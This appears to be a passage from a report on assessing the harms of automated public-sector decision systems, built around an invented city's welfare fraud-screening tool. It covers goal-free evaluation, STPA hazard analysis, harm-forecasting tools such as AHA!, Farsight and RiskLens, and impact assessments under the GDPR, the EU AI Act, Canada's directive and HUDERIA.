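A welfare decision can affect someone's rent, health, family and trust in government, and no evaluator can follow every effect. *Evaluating unintended consequences*, a report on a workshop with 14 senior policymakers and evaluators, records that some participants thought it would never be practical to track every effect outside a policy's scope, while others thought better methods could do it. Scriven's answer was that every evaluator who cares about side effects faces thousands of possible variables, and that a list of three or ten goals hardly shortens the search. That is a fair reply to evaluators who use goals as a guide to side effects, but it does not help anyone choose what to measure. The choice is also politically awkward, because an evaluator who measures an unwanted effect instead of the official goal may have to explain why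 they picked it.

Critics also suspect that an evaluator who ignores the owner's goals will substitute their own. The evaluation scholar Jane Davidson replies that a competent evaluator uses values they can defend, and that the preferences of a programme's staff are no better a standard. Scriven's standard was the needs of the people affected, which he wanted evaluators to assess separately. Youker considers this assessment unnecessary and leaves it out. That saves time, but the evaluator still needs some basis for calling an effect good or bad in the fourth step. For decisions by public bodies, fundamental rights provide part of that basis, since neither the owner nor the evaluator can choose them to suit the result.

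Owners have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a system meets their goals. A city that pays for a tool to find incorrect claims has to tell taxpayers whether the tool finds any. Scriven accepted this and intended goal-free evaluation to supplement goal-based evaluation. Different evaluators can carry out the two at the same time, or one evaluator can start without knowing the goals and learn them later. The reverse order does not work because an evaluator who already knows the goals cannot forget them.

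### Twelve evaluations in practice

*What, How, and Why?* (Youker, 2019) compares 12 goal-free evaluations of programmes ranging from a summer school to international development projects. Eleven of the evaluations supplemented goal-based work. Ten used interviews, usually with the people the programme served. Only six had a procedure for screening the evaluators from the goals, while in five the evaluators ignored the goals.

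Scriven wrote in 1991 that every pure goal-free evaluation he knew of that followed a goal-based one had found substantial new side effects. But he invented the method, and Youker and Ingraham found no empirical studies of it other than two doctoral dissertations. Youker's 12 cases do not make up for the lack of studies, because he chose them for their documentation and relied on what the evaluators reported. It is therefore unknown whether evaluators who are screened from a program's goals find more side effects than goal-based evaluators who are also asked to look for them.

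Eleven of the 12 evaluations took place during or after the programme. The exception, a study of a training course for camp counsellors, tested participants' knowledge before and after the course, so its evaluators also needed the course to happen. Goal-free evaluators observe effects, so they cannot evaluate a system that nobody has used. To use the method before full deployment, the owner has to run a trial in which the system affects real decisions. A silent trial would not be enough, because its output does not affect applicants.

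### A blinded reviewer in the invented city

Suppose the invented city tries its screening tool on 5,000 applications and picks files at random from another 5,000. It hires an outside reviewer and appoints a clerk as the screener. The clerk withholds the business case, the vendor's presentation and the hit-rate target from the reviewer, and says only that the office handles some applications differently.

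The reviewer watches officials at work, reads the letters they send and interviews applicants from both halves, including some who gave up. The reviewer asks open questions, such as what happened after the person applied and how they managed in the meantime. Several people say officials asked for the same bank statements three times. The reviewer then checks the office's records.

| | Random checks | Screening tool |
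|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 500 | 500 |
| Investigations that find a problem | 35 | 250 |
| Honest applicants investigated | 465 | 250 |
| Average delay for each of them | 10 days | 40 days |
| Total delay for honest applicants | 4,650 days | 10,000 days |

The hit rate has risen from 7% to 50%, and the city investigates far fewer honest people. But the total delay for honest people has more than doubled, because investigators check randomly selected files only briefly but treat flagged ones as suspicious.

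The reviewer would probably guess the goal within a day from hearing officials discuss flags and suspicious files. This matters less than it might seem because, as Youker points out, product testers do not avoid learning manufacturers' goals either. They just give those goals no special weight.

A more serious limit of interviews is that applicants know what happened to them but not how often it happened to others, so they could not have told a reviewer that Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged parents more often. To find that out, the reviewer needs records of who was flagged and has to think of comparing parents with everyone else.

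### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Hazard analysis can begin before a system is built. One of the older methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), dates from the 1940s. Analysts list the steps of a process and the ways each could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to set priorities. If the city's software sometimes lost a flag, the scores might be 4, 3 and 5, for a priority of 60.

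In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that every part of a complex system can work as designed while the parts together cause harm. She therefore treated safety as a problem of control, which depends on who can act on what and what they know when they act. STPA grew out of this view, and engineers have used it in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method. Its users look for ways harm could happen without estimating how likely each one is.

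*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE. It explains the basic terms with the example of a roof repair. The loss to prevent is a worker's death, and the hazard is an unprotected edge. The builder can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof lies outside the system boundary.

### The welfare tool, step by step

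Analysts begin with losses, meaning things of value that someone involved could lose. PHASE recommends four to six, and no more than ten. The city might list these:

- L1: An eligible person goes without money they need.
- L2: A person loses privacy without good reason.
- L3: A group loses equal treatment.
- L4: A person loses the chance to answer a suspicion.
- L5: The public loses money to incorrect claims.

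A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. A late payment, for instance, makes someone lose their home if they have no savings and an impatient landlord.

| Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| H1: An eligible applicant's payment is on hold with no date for a decision | L1 |
| H2: Investigators have bank records that the case does not require | L2 |
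| H3: Honest applicants from one group face investigation more often than others | L1, L3 |
| H4: An applicant is under a suspicion that nobody has explained to them | L1, L4 |
| H5: The office is about to pay a claim that contains a clear error | L5 |

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back. Managers set the tool's threshold and the number of investigators. The tool flags applications. Investigators request records and hold, pay or refuse claims. In the other direction, applicants send documents, investigators record results, and managers receive a monthly hit rate. The diagram shows that managers decide how many people the tool will flag, but nobody tells them how long those people wait.

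The tool's place in the diagram depends on the office's rules. If investigators may disregard a flag, the tool only informs them. If they must hold the payment whenever a flag appears, the tool in effect controls the payment, even if the city says that people make the decisions. In PHASE, analysts determine which case applies from how people actually work.

The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA defines four ways, shown here for the decision to hold a payment.

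| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes it when they should not | An investigator holds a payment over a detail that cannot affect eligibility | H1 |
| Nobody takes it when someone should | An investigator lets a payment go ahead despite a clear error | H5 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An investigator holds a payment before sending the letter that explains why | H4 |
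| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The hold continues after the applicant has sent the missing document | H1 |

Other actions lead to the remaining hazards. An investigator who demands a year of bank statements when one month would be enough creates H2. A tool that relies on an input closely linked to nationality can create H3.

In the last step, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which PHASE calls loss scenarios. A hold might last too long because the investigator believes the applicant never replied, when the document is in another department's inbox. A backlog could also cause the delay. Suppose the tool flags 20 applications a week and the investigators can close 20 cases. In a recession, applications rise by half and the tool flags 30. After ten weeks, 100 cases are waiting and each new one takes five weeks to reach the front of the queue, even though the tool is as accurate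 as before and every investigator is working at the usual speed.

Each scenario suggests a safety requirement. The office could release a payment after 14 days unless an official records a specific reason to keep holding it. Managers could receive waiting times along with the hit rate, and the software could refuse to register a hold until the explanatory letter has gone out.

This kind of analysis would probably have exposed the most dangerous step in Robodebt, where officials treated an unanswered letter as confirmation of a debt. A control diagram would show this as an action taken without feedback. But hazards are easy to find in hindsight, and officials who went ahead despite their own lawyers' warning could have ignored a hazard analysis too.

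### Trials of the method on machine learning

PHASE was developed through three case studies: an insulin pump that learns its patient's needs, software that makes images from text, and a Dutch hospital's model for warning doctors about sepsis in premature babies. The sepsis model was running in the background without influencing treatment. The lead analyst consulted its developers and their published paper, and listed as a hazard that the training data might contain features present only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The first Epic Sepsis Model appears to have had this weakness. The analysis also covered the possibility that a doctor misunderstands an alarm and makes the wrong diagnosis, which could happen even if the model passed an accuracy audit. Because the analyst drew on experts and earlier research, we cannot tell how much the method itself contributed to these findings.

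In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and FMEA to image-generating software. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining several models in a product, and using the product to plan a film. Each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours. With STPA they identified 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions in the three stages respectively, and with FMEA they identified 22, 14 and 11 failures, a total of 47 for each method.

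The two methods' findings differed more in content than in number. With both methods, the researchers noticed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words that particular social groups use. With STPA, they also noticed that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. An STPA diagram includes relations between teams, whereas an FMEA of a filter concentrates on the filter. The researchers believed some of their findings were new, but could compare them only with published concerns. Nobody checked which predicted problems occurred, so the counts measure only how many problems each method predicted.

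Practitioners like the approach but doubt that their employers would support it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Many liked the idea of starting with the people affected and what they could lose. Others said that product teams are rewarded for launching quickly, and that a company might have to hire a new kind of employee to do the work. These were first impressions, formed after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

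Engineers have also adapted STPA for machine learning in cars and other machines. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys these versions because it was unclear how effective or widely applicable they were. It also proposes a new version, which extends the control diagram to the development of the model, and tries it on an automatic braking system.

### Who lists the losses

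The main weakness of STPA is its dependence on the losses listed at the start. If the city had left out L2, its analysts would have had no reason to treat collecting unnecessary bank records as a hazard. They might have recommended collecting more, to reduce L5. An incomplete list of losses can therefore fail in the same way as an incomplete objective.

PHASE's worked example, an analysis of a judge's use of COMPAS, illustrates the difficulty. It lists four losses: the developer's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. Two concern the reputations of the people who built or used the tool. The defendant's freedom is not named, and a reader has to assume it belongs under justice.

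The PHASE team responds that an explicit list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. This works only if people outside the project can see the list, so a public agency has good reason to publish it. The team also recommends comparing the results of several analysts with different backgrounds. An agency could also draw on suggestions from applicants, court rulings and lists of harms generated by language models.

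An analysis can also miss effects outside the system boundary. If the city's analysts include only the tool and its investigators, they will not consider whether the benefit rules are so complicated that honest people make mistakes. STPA also does not settle whether a system should exist. The practitioner interview study gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis might make it slightly safer, but would not answer the objection to automating that judgment at all.

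A trial can reveal losses that the analysts missed. If the city's goal-free reviewer finds that applicants borrow from moneylenders while their payments are on hold, the analysts can add debt to their list of losses and look for the decisions that cause it. They might then require the office to pay part of the benefit during an investigation, since a shorter deadline alone would still leave applicants without payments while they wait.

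## Forecasting harms with affected people and language models

A hazard analysis covers only the losses on its starting list, so an agency needs a good way to build that list before launch. It can ask people the system is likely to affect, look up what went wrong with similar systems, or prompt a language model. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly by counting the harms each produces or asking reviewers whether they are plausible. Neither test shows whether the harms later occur. A language model could list 300 plausible harms for the invented city's screening tool and still omit the one that makes applicants miss their rent.

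### Asking people for stories

People who depend on a welfare office know things that its software team may not, such as what happens at home when a payment is late. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, tested a way to collect such knowledge, though their subject was AI-generated content in the news. Through an online survey platform, they recruited 156 EU residents, split equally among news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and technology developers. For £11, each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which the technology caused harm.

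The researchers discarded 20 stories as off topic and 17 because they suspected a chatbot had written them. In the remaining 119, all three groups described job losses and inaccurate news. Only news consumers wrote about mental harm, only content creators about the blurred line between journalism and advertising, and only developers about freedom of expression. Consumers and creators wrote about lost revenue, but developers did not. With about 40 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance, but a company that had asked only its developers would have missed several harms.

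Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited to balance ethnicity, age and sex. Participants named tasks that AI could do now or in five to ten years, and chose the one AI would change most. They described how misuse or failure of that application could cause harm, who would suffer most and how badly. They then described the good and bad results if nobody ever built the application, and decided whether somebody should.

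Many of the participants' answers matched experts' lists of AI harms, but some added to them. About 5% to 6% of answers mentioned a loss of trust in institutions, such as patients trusting medical professionals less. Participants were also asked about not building the application, and the harm they expected from going without it predicted their final decision better than the harm or benefit they expected from having it. An agency that asks only what harm its new tool might cause therefore leaves out the harm of going without it, which matters a great deal to people's judgment.

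Both studies recruited people who had signed up for paid online surveys, and neither selected them because a system had made a decision about them. In Kieslich and colleagues' final sample, 106 of the 119 participants were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. An online survey about South Africa's relief grant would also miss people who were shut out by the online application. A welfare agency could better reach affected people by paying applicants, including some who gave up, to be interviewed by phone or in person.

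Consultation can also be a formality. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes a scale of participation that runs from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the work, and warns that claims about representation can give a survey an "illusion of rigor". Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients had more standing than a survey sample, but the city could still ignore its advice to stop Smart Check. The city would reply that the council's objections did change the model, and that elected officials should make the final decision. An agency can make consultation less of a formality by publishing each objection and how it responded.

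### AHA!, a grid of people and errors

In 2020, after the pandemic led the UK to cancel school-leaving exams, the government used an algorithm to predict students' results. About 40% of students received lower grades than expected, and universities had to cope with unexpected numbers of new students. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, cite this case to show how many kinds of people one system can affect. Their tool, AHA!, combines types of people with types of error:

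1. The user describes the system and chooses errors to consider, such as false positives or repeated mistakes.
2. A language model, GPT-3, suggests who might be affected, including indirectly, and the user corrects the list.
3. The tool makes a grid with a row for each type of person and a column for each error, and puts the beginning of a story in each cell.
4. Paid online workers and GPT-3 complete the stories.
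5. The user reviews the resulting harms.

For the invented city, one story might begin: "You are an applicant's landlord. The system flags the application although nothing is wrong with it. You may be harmed because..." A worker might complete the last sentence by writing that the rent arrives late.

Buçinca and colleagues tried the tool on hiring, lending, disease diagnosis, online moderation and the monitoring of workplace messages. They collected 4,113 answers from 98 workers and GPT-3, and judged only 7% to be nonsensical or not harms. In three of the five scenarios, false positives led to significantly different kinds of harm than false negatives, which supports giving the two types of error separate columns.

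The workers' and GPT-3's answers also complemented each other. For hiring, the workers' answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm for each type of person, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the two sets together covered 13.6. However, a combined list can never be shorter than either of its parts, and this one drew on about twice as many answers, so asking twice as many workers might have produced some of the same gain.

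Nine specialists in responsible AI then reviewed the results. All found sensible harms they thought they would have missed, such as the stress on content moderators. Some feared that sorting through so many suggestions would become a burden, or that teams would paste them into a form without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend that teams think for themselves first and use the tool as a check.

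Each AHA! story starts with an error, so the tool is poorly suited to finding harms, such as invasions of privacy, from a system that works as intended. Rotterdam's use of people's relationship histories would have been intrusive even if every flag had been correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the columns could also cover principles, so a user could add a column for privacy.

### Farsight, a warning while people build

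Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It compares those instructions with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, and shows a stronger warning when it finds a larger number of similar reports. A sidebar lists these reports. It also shows possible uses of the application and a harm for each use, both suggested by a language model. The builder can also open a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, then the people affected, then the harms, and can edit any part of it.

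*Farsight* (2024) reports a test of its tool with 42 Google employees. Participants first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids on a different application, and finally listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again unaided. The average number of harms rose by 2.4 among the 14 people who had used the full tool and by 3.0 among the 14 who had used a simpler version without the diagram. It did not rise among the 14 who had used a document of existing guidance. At first, most participants started from technical faults. After using the tools, more of them started from who would use the application and how.

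It is much less clear whether the additional harms were worth listing. Seven reviewers, four of whom also wrote the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of the harms, with three reviewers for each harm. The average ratings did not change significantly. But the reviewers' agreement scores were only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three reviewers rated the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

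Some of Farsight's suggestions were generic or far-fetched. For a maths tutor, it brought up general articles about chatbots inventing facts, and suggested that scammers might use the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. A few participants said that even the odd suggestions gave them ideas. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a newer tool that instructs its model to be specific. The instructions give "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer, and the misclassification of CVs with non-English names as a good one. The second answer is more useful because someone can test it, but a model can write it without any evidence that the system misclassifies those CVs.

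Language models can also replace the participants. For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), researchers had a model write 300-word stories about AI in the news, similar to those Kieslich and colleagues collected from people. This is cheap, but the model has no first-hand experience of things like waiting for a benefit payment. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that such output may reflect biases in the training data, and calls for systematic checks of which kinds of harm different models can produce.

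### RiskLens and the record of past incidents

Farsight looks for incidents with similar wording, which can miss a relevant failure in another field. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to choose incidents by what they have in common with a new product. The user enters a description of the product, its technologies and its purposes. A language model, GPT-4o, then classifies it by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A separate ranking model scores every incident in the collection:

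score = σ(Σᵢ βᵢmᵢ + β_text · similarity + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is that feature's weight. The similarity term compares the two descriptions, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. With the published weights, matching on the type of technology would raise an incident's score from 0.50 to 0.76, while matching on how people interact with the product would raise it only to 0.62. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a scenario describing how something similar could happen with the new product, risk ratings, and suggestions for reducing the risk.

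Tang and colleagues tested the ranking against a simpler method that uses only text similarity. For 50 products, GPT-4o judged which method had found the more relevant incident, and chose RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. However, GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the ranking model, so the test partly measures how well that model learned to match GPT-4o's judgments.

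In one comparison relevant to welfare agencies, RiskLens lost to the simpler method. For a business analytics platform, RiskLens chose an incident about ChatGPT using people's conversations as training data, while the simpler method found a case in which an insurer's AI had denied patients coverage for care. GPT-4o picked the insurance case because it involved automated decisions with serious consequences.

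Tang and colleagues also asked 21 graduate students and researchers to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. Participants' comments led the team to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and local regulations.

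The incidents RiskLens uses are a skewed sample because they come from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that can include only what somebody has made public. Michigan's false fraud findings became well known after lawyers, auditors and journalists pursued them. A person who gives up on a claim without knowing that software was involved leaves no public record. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that a type of system is safe.

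Unlike invented stories, past incidents show that a harm can happen. An agency can supplement public collections of incidents with its own records of complaints, appeals and tribunal rulings. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* trains language models on news coverage of AI harms to widen the range of harms they suggest. This may add variety, but it retains the press's bias towards newsworthy harms.

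### Whether the forecasts come true

None of these studies followed a system after launch to see which of the predicted harms occurred. Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens on 150 products from a later period than its training data, and GPT-4o picked RiskLens's choices for 85.3% of them. But this again measured how relevant the past incidents were, not whether the new products later caused harm.

Kieslich and colleagues do not intend their scenarios as predictions. They consider the future too uncertain to predict and want plausible stories that help people discuss which developments they would accept. Stories written for that purpose should not be judged by whether they come true. But an agency that relies on a list of harms to decide that a system is safe to launch is using the list as a forecast.

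The closest thing to a check on such forecasts comes from computer security. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared a ranking of language model risks by about 29 practitioners with one based on 6,639 recorded incidents. The agreement score was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may have been no better than chance. Misinformation, for instance, ranked 13th among the practitioners but second in the incident data.

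This does not show that the practitioners were wrong, because they ranked risks by importance, not frequency, and the incidents had already happened. Good defences can also prevent the incidents that would have put a serious risk in the records. Some threats they ranked highly, such as tampering with an AI agent's stored memory, are so new that few incidents exist. Comparing the same ranking with incidents from the next few years would test the practitioners' foresight.

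A welfare agency could run such a test on its own system. Suppose the invented city makes two lists of harms before launch, and an independent reviewer later finds that 12 harms occurred in the first year.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Harms forecast | 40 | 400 |
| Harms that occurred and were on the list | 6 | 9 |
| Share of the 12 harms that the list included | 50% | 75% |
| Share of forecasts that came true | 15% | 2% |

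The long list catches three more harms, but at ten minutes per forecast, staff would need 67 hours to review it, compared with about 7 for the short list. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how serious those three harms are. If a study only counted forecasts, the long list would score ten times as high.

The city would have to write each forecast precisely enough that the reviewer could find it wrong. For example, "parents wait longer than other applicants" would be easier to test than "unfair treatment", which would match almost anything the reviewer found. The city would also need to record what it did about each forecast, because otherwise a harm that staff prevented would look like a false alarm. As in goal-free evaluation, the reviewer should look for harms before seeing the lists.

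Testing language models on old cases is less reliable. A recent model has probably read about Robodebt in its training data, so it could recall the false debts instead of predicting them. A fair test needs systems whose harms came to light after the model's training data ends. Tang and colleagues already have some of the material: 9,688 products from before November 2024 and 1,688 incidents added to their collection since then. They could check which of those products, or others like them, appear in the later incidents, although most small products would never make the news even if they did harm.

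## Impact assessments before deployment

A city that has listed the harms its screening tool might cause still has to judge how serious each one is and whether to go ahead. An impact assessment documents that judgment before deployment. European Union and Canadian laws require some organisations to complete one, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a voluntary method called HUDERIA.

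| Assessment | Who has to do it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people | The organisation consults the data protection authority if a high risk remains |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, from 2 December 2027 | The organisation sends the results to a market surveillance authority |
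| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments | A score determines the safeguards, and the department publishes the results |
| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Nobody | The organisation decides what to do with the results |

### Data protection comes first

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation doing an impact assessment must describe how it will use personal data and why, judge whether that use is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and plan how to address those risks. Some uses always require an assessment, including extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. The organisation must also ask the people affected for their views "where appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

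The invented city's tool would need such an assessment because it evaluates every applicant and helps officials decide whose payment to put on hold. If the city concluded that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, Article 36 would require it to consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. But the city makes that judgment itself, so it could miss the consultation if it were too optimistic about its safeguards.

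Spain's data protection authority fined FC Barcelona €500,000 for launching an online membership census without a legally compliant impact assessment, according to VinciWorks' *GDPR lessons from the €500k fine against FC Barcelona*. By then, more than 112,000 members had used the census's facial verification and more than 72,000 had created voice profiles.

Article 35 covers risks to all rights and freedoms. According to a May 2026 note for the European Commission's research ethics team, assessors in practice pay limited attention to rights other than data protection, and they obscure their reasoning about those other rights by justifying their conclusions in the language of data protection (described in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The invented city could store every bank statement securely and delete it on time, and still leave honest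 applicants without money for 40 days.

### The narrow scope of Article 27

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is meant to cover this wider range of harms. An organisation that plans to use a high-risk AI system has to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system may affect, and the specific risks to them. It also has to explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but does not need the authority's approval.

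The duty applies to only some of the organisations that use high-risk AI. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to filter job applicants is not on the list, although the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk area. The system's developer has to manage risks to fundamental rights, but the employer does not have to assess how the system might affect its applicants.

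The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warns in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this definition may exclude simpler systems that can still discriminate. Robodebt would probably not have met the definition, because its income averaging was a simple rule written entirely by people. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers simple rules as well as machine learning.

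A further exemption, known as the filter, covers systems in high-risk areas that do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they do only preparatory work. Developers decide for themselves whether it applies. FRA cites software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help determine their country of origin. A developer might call this preparatory, but if the software is wrong and no official corrects it, the person could lose protection. The filter does not cover systems that profile people, so the invented city could not use it for its screening tool.

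Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027. The official template is still a draft, which the Commission published on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited organisations to test the draft on one of their own systems. The template's questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft notice explains who has to answer them and when. Once the Commission adopts the final version, organisations will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

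### Whether to build the system at all

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) starts with an analysis of a system's purpose, design and setting. This can lead to a finding that the system is harmless enough to need no further assessment, a decision not to build or use it, or a fuller study. The fuller study can include consulting people the system may affect, assessing the risks in detail, and planning how to reduce them and provide remedies.

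A list of "zero questions" helps with the initial decision. One is whether existing methods would solve the problem better, given the additional risk from AI. Others concern the quality of the data and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to control the risks. The invented city might realise at this stage that many incorrect claims come from a confusing question on the form, and that it could reduce them by rewriting the question, without a screening tool.

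The method uses four measures of each possible harm: how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, how reversible it is, and how likely it is. Users choose how to combine them, but the Council of Europe suggests considering grave effects on a few people as well as minor effects on many. The April 2026 edition contains lists of risk factors and examples, but the detailed guidance on involving affected people was still to be written.

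### Four rights in the invented city

The Commission's May 2026 note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), gives more definite instructions for rating harms. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote it for researchers who want EU funding for projects that use AI. According to its legal notice, the advice is not official EU guidance, though the method follows the AI Act's requirements.

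Mantelero had earlier led the group that developed a similar model for Catalonia. The version published by AZOP (2025), Croatia's data protection authority, sets out the scales. For each right, the team rates four factors as low, medium, high or very high, and combines them in three steps:

1. The probability of the harm and people's exposure to it give its likelihood. Exposure runs from very few of the people the system may affect to almost all of them.
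2. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it give its severity. The lowest level of effort covers lost time and irritation, and the highest covers harm that people cannot overcome, such as long-term illness.
3. Likelihood and severity give the overall impact on that right.

At each step, the team looks up a pair of ratings in a table called a matrix. In the first two matrices, two equal ratings produce a result at the same level, so a high probability and a high exposure give a high likelihood. For simplicity, the two factors behind each rating are equal in the following example.

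| Right | Possible impact of the city's tool | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The tool reads every applicant's bank records | Very high | Medium |
| Good administration | A confusing letter makes most applicants phone the office | High | Low |
| Non-discrimination | Officials investigate honest parents more often than other honest applicants | Medium | High |
| Social assistance | An honest applicant cannot buy food or medicine and suffers lasting damage to their health | Low | Very high |

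The team then looks for ways to reduce each impact and rates it again. If the city paid part of the benefit during an investigation, a wrongly flagged applicant might still face extra costs and stress but would be much less likely to become ill. The team might then lower the severity in the last row to medium. The risk that remains after such measures is called the residual risk. The team repeats the process if this risk is still too high or if circumstances change.

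Mantelero's method does not allow severity levels to be averaged into a single figure for the whole system, because the law protects each right separately and a small impact on one cannot make up for a large impact on another. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 4, the average severity in the table is 2.5. Adding four more rights on which the tool had little effect would lower the average to 1.75, although no applicant would be any safer.

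The city can still weigh competing interests, but only after it has rated each right. In one of the Catalan trials, for example, the assessors accepted some loss of students' privacy because of the benefits for their education. The method therefore does not prevent a city from sacrificing applicants' privacy to save money, but it does require the city to state which right it is compromising and for which interest. An average would hide this.

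The ratings also depend on seemingly minor choices. The tool wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 applicants, or 5%, so the team might rate exposure to a needless investigation as low. If the team counted only the 1,000 people the tool flags, half would be affected, and the rating would go up. The method defines exposure relative to the people the system may affect, here all applicants, but a team that wanted a particular rating could argue about who belongs in that group.

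Different teams may also rate the same harm differently. In the Farsight study, reviewers' ratings of likelihood and severity agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Those reviewers rated short descriptions of harms. A city's team would know the system and could discuss each rating, so its members might agree more. The city could test this by having two teams assess the tool separately and comparing the results.

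### How Canada's points add up

Canadian federal departments answer a questionnaire that awards points for the risks of an automated decision system. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels: Level I is up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. Requirements such as outside review become stricter at higher levels. In the 2024 version, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

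Mantelero (2024) criticises this scoring in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. In the version he analysed, questions about rights accounted for at most 20 of 126 points. A system with the worst possible score on rights and no other points would have reached 16%, well within the lowest level. Such a system is unlikely in practice, because software with serious effects on people usually gets points for other things too, such as the personal data it uses. But the problem also arises in less extreme cases, as two invented systems show.

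| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for effects on rights (maximum 20) | 20 | 4 |
| All other points (maximum 106) | 30 | 62 |
| Total | 50 (40%) | 66 (52%) |
| Level | II | III |
| Who can make the decision | Software alone | A human |

A department might use a simple program that can wrongly cut off someone's only income and a complicated one that sorts requests for a minor permit. It would have to put a human in charge of the permits but could let software cut off the income.

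Safeguards can also lower a system's level without reducing its most serious harm. A department that earned at least 80% of the available points for mitigation could deduct 15% from the system's risk score. This would lower System B's score to 56 and move it down to Level II. The deduction is the same whether or not the safeguards address the system's worst effect.

Canada's approach has two advantages over Mantelero's. A department's score automatically determines what it must do, whereas a city using Mantelero's method could rate an impact as very high and then choose a weak response. The department also publishes its answers, so outsiders can dispute them. Canada could keep the automatic requirements and still catch a single grave harm by assigning a system to the highest level whenever it receives the worst answer on any one right, whatever its total score.

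### What organisations do now

For the 2025 report, FRA conducted 38 interviews with developers and users of potentially high-risk AI and with experts. The systems covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, and were in use or under development in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain or Sweden. None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, although some also tested for bias.

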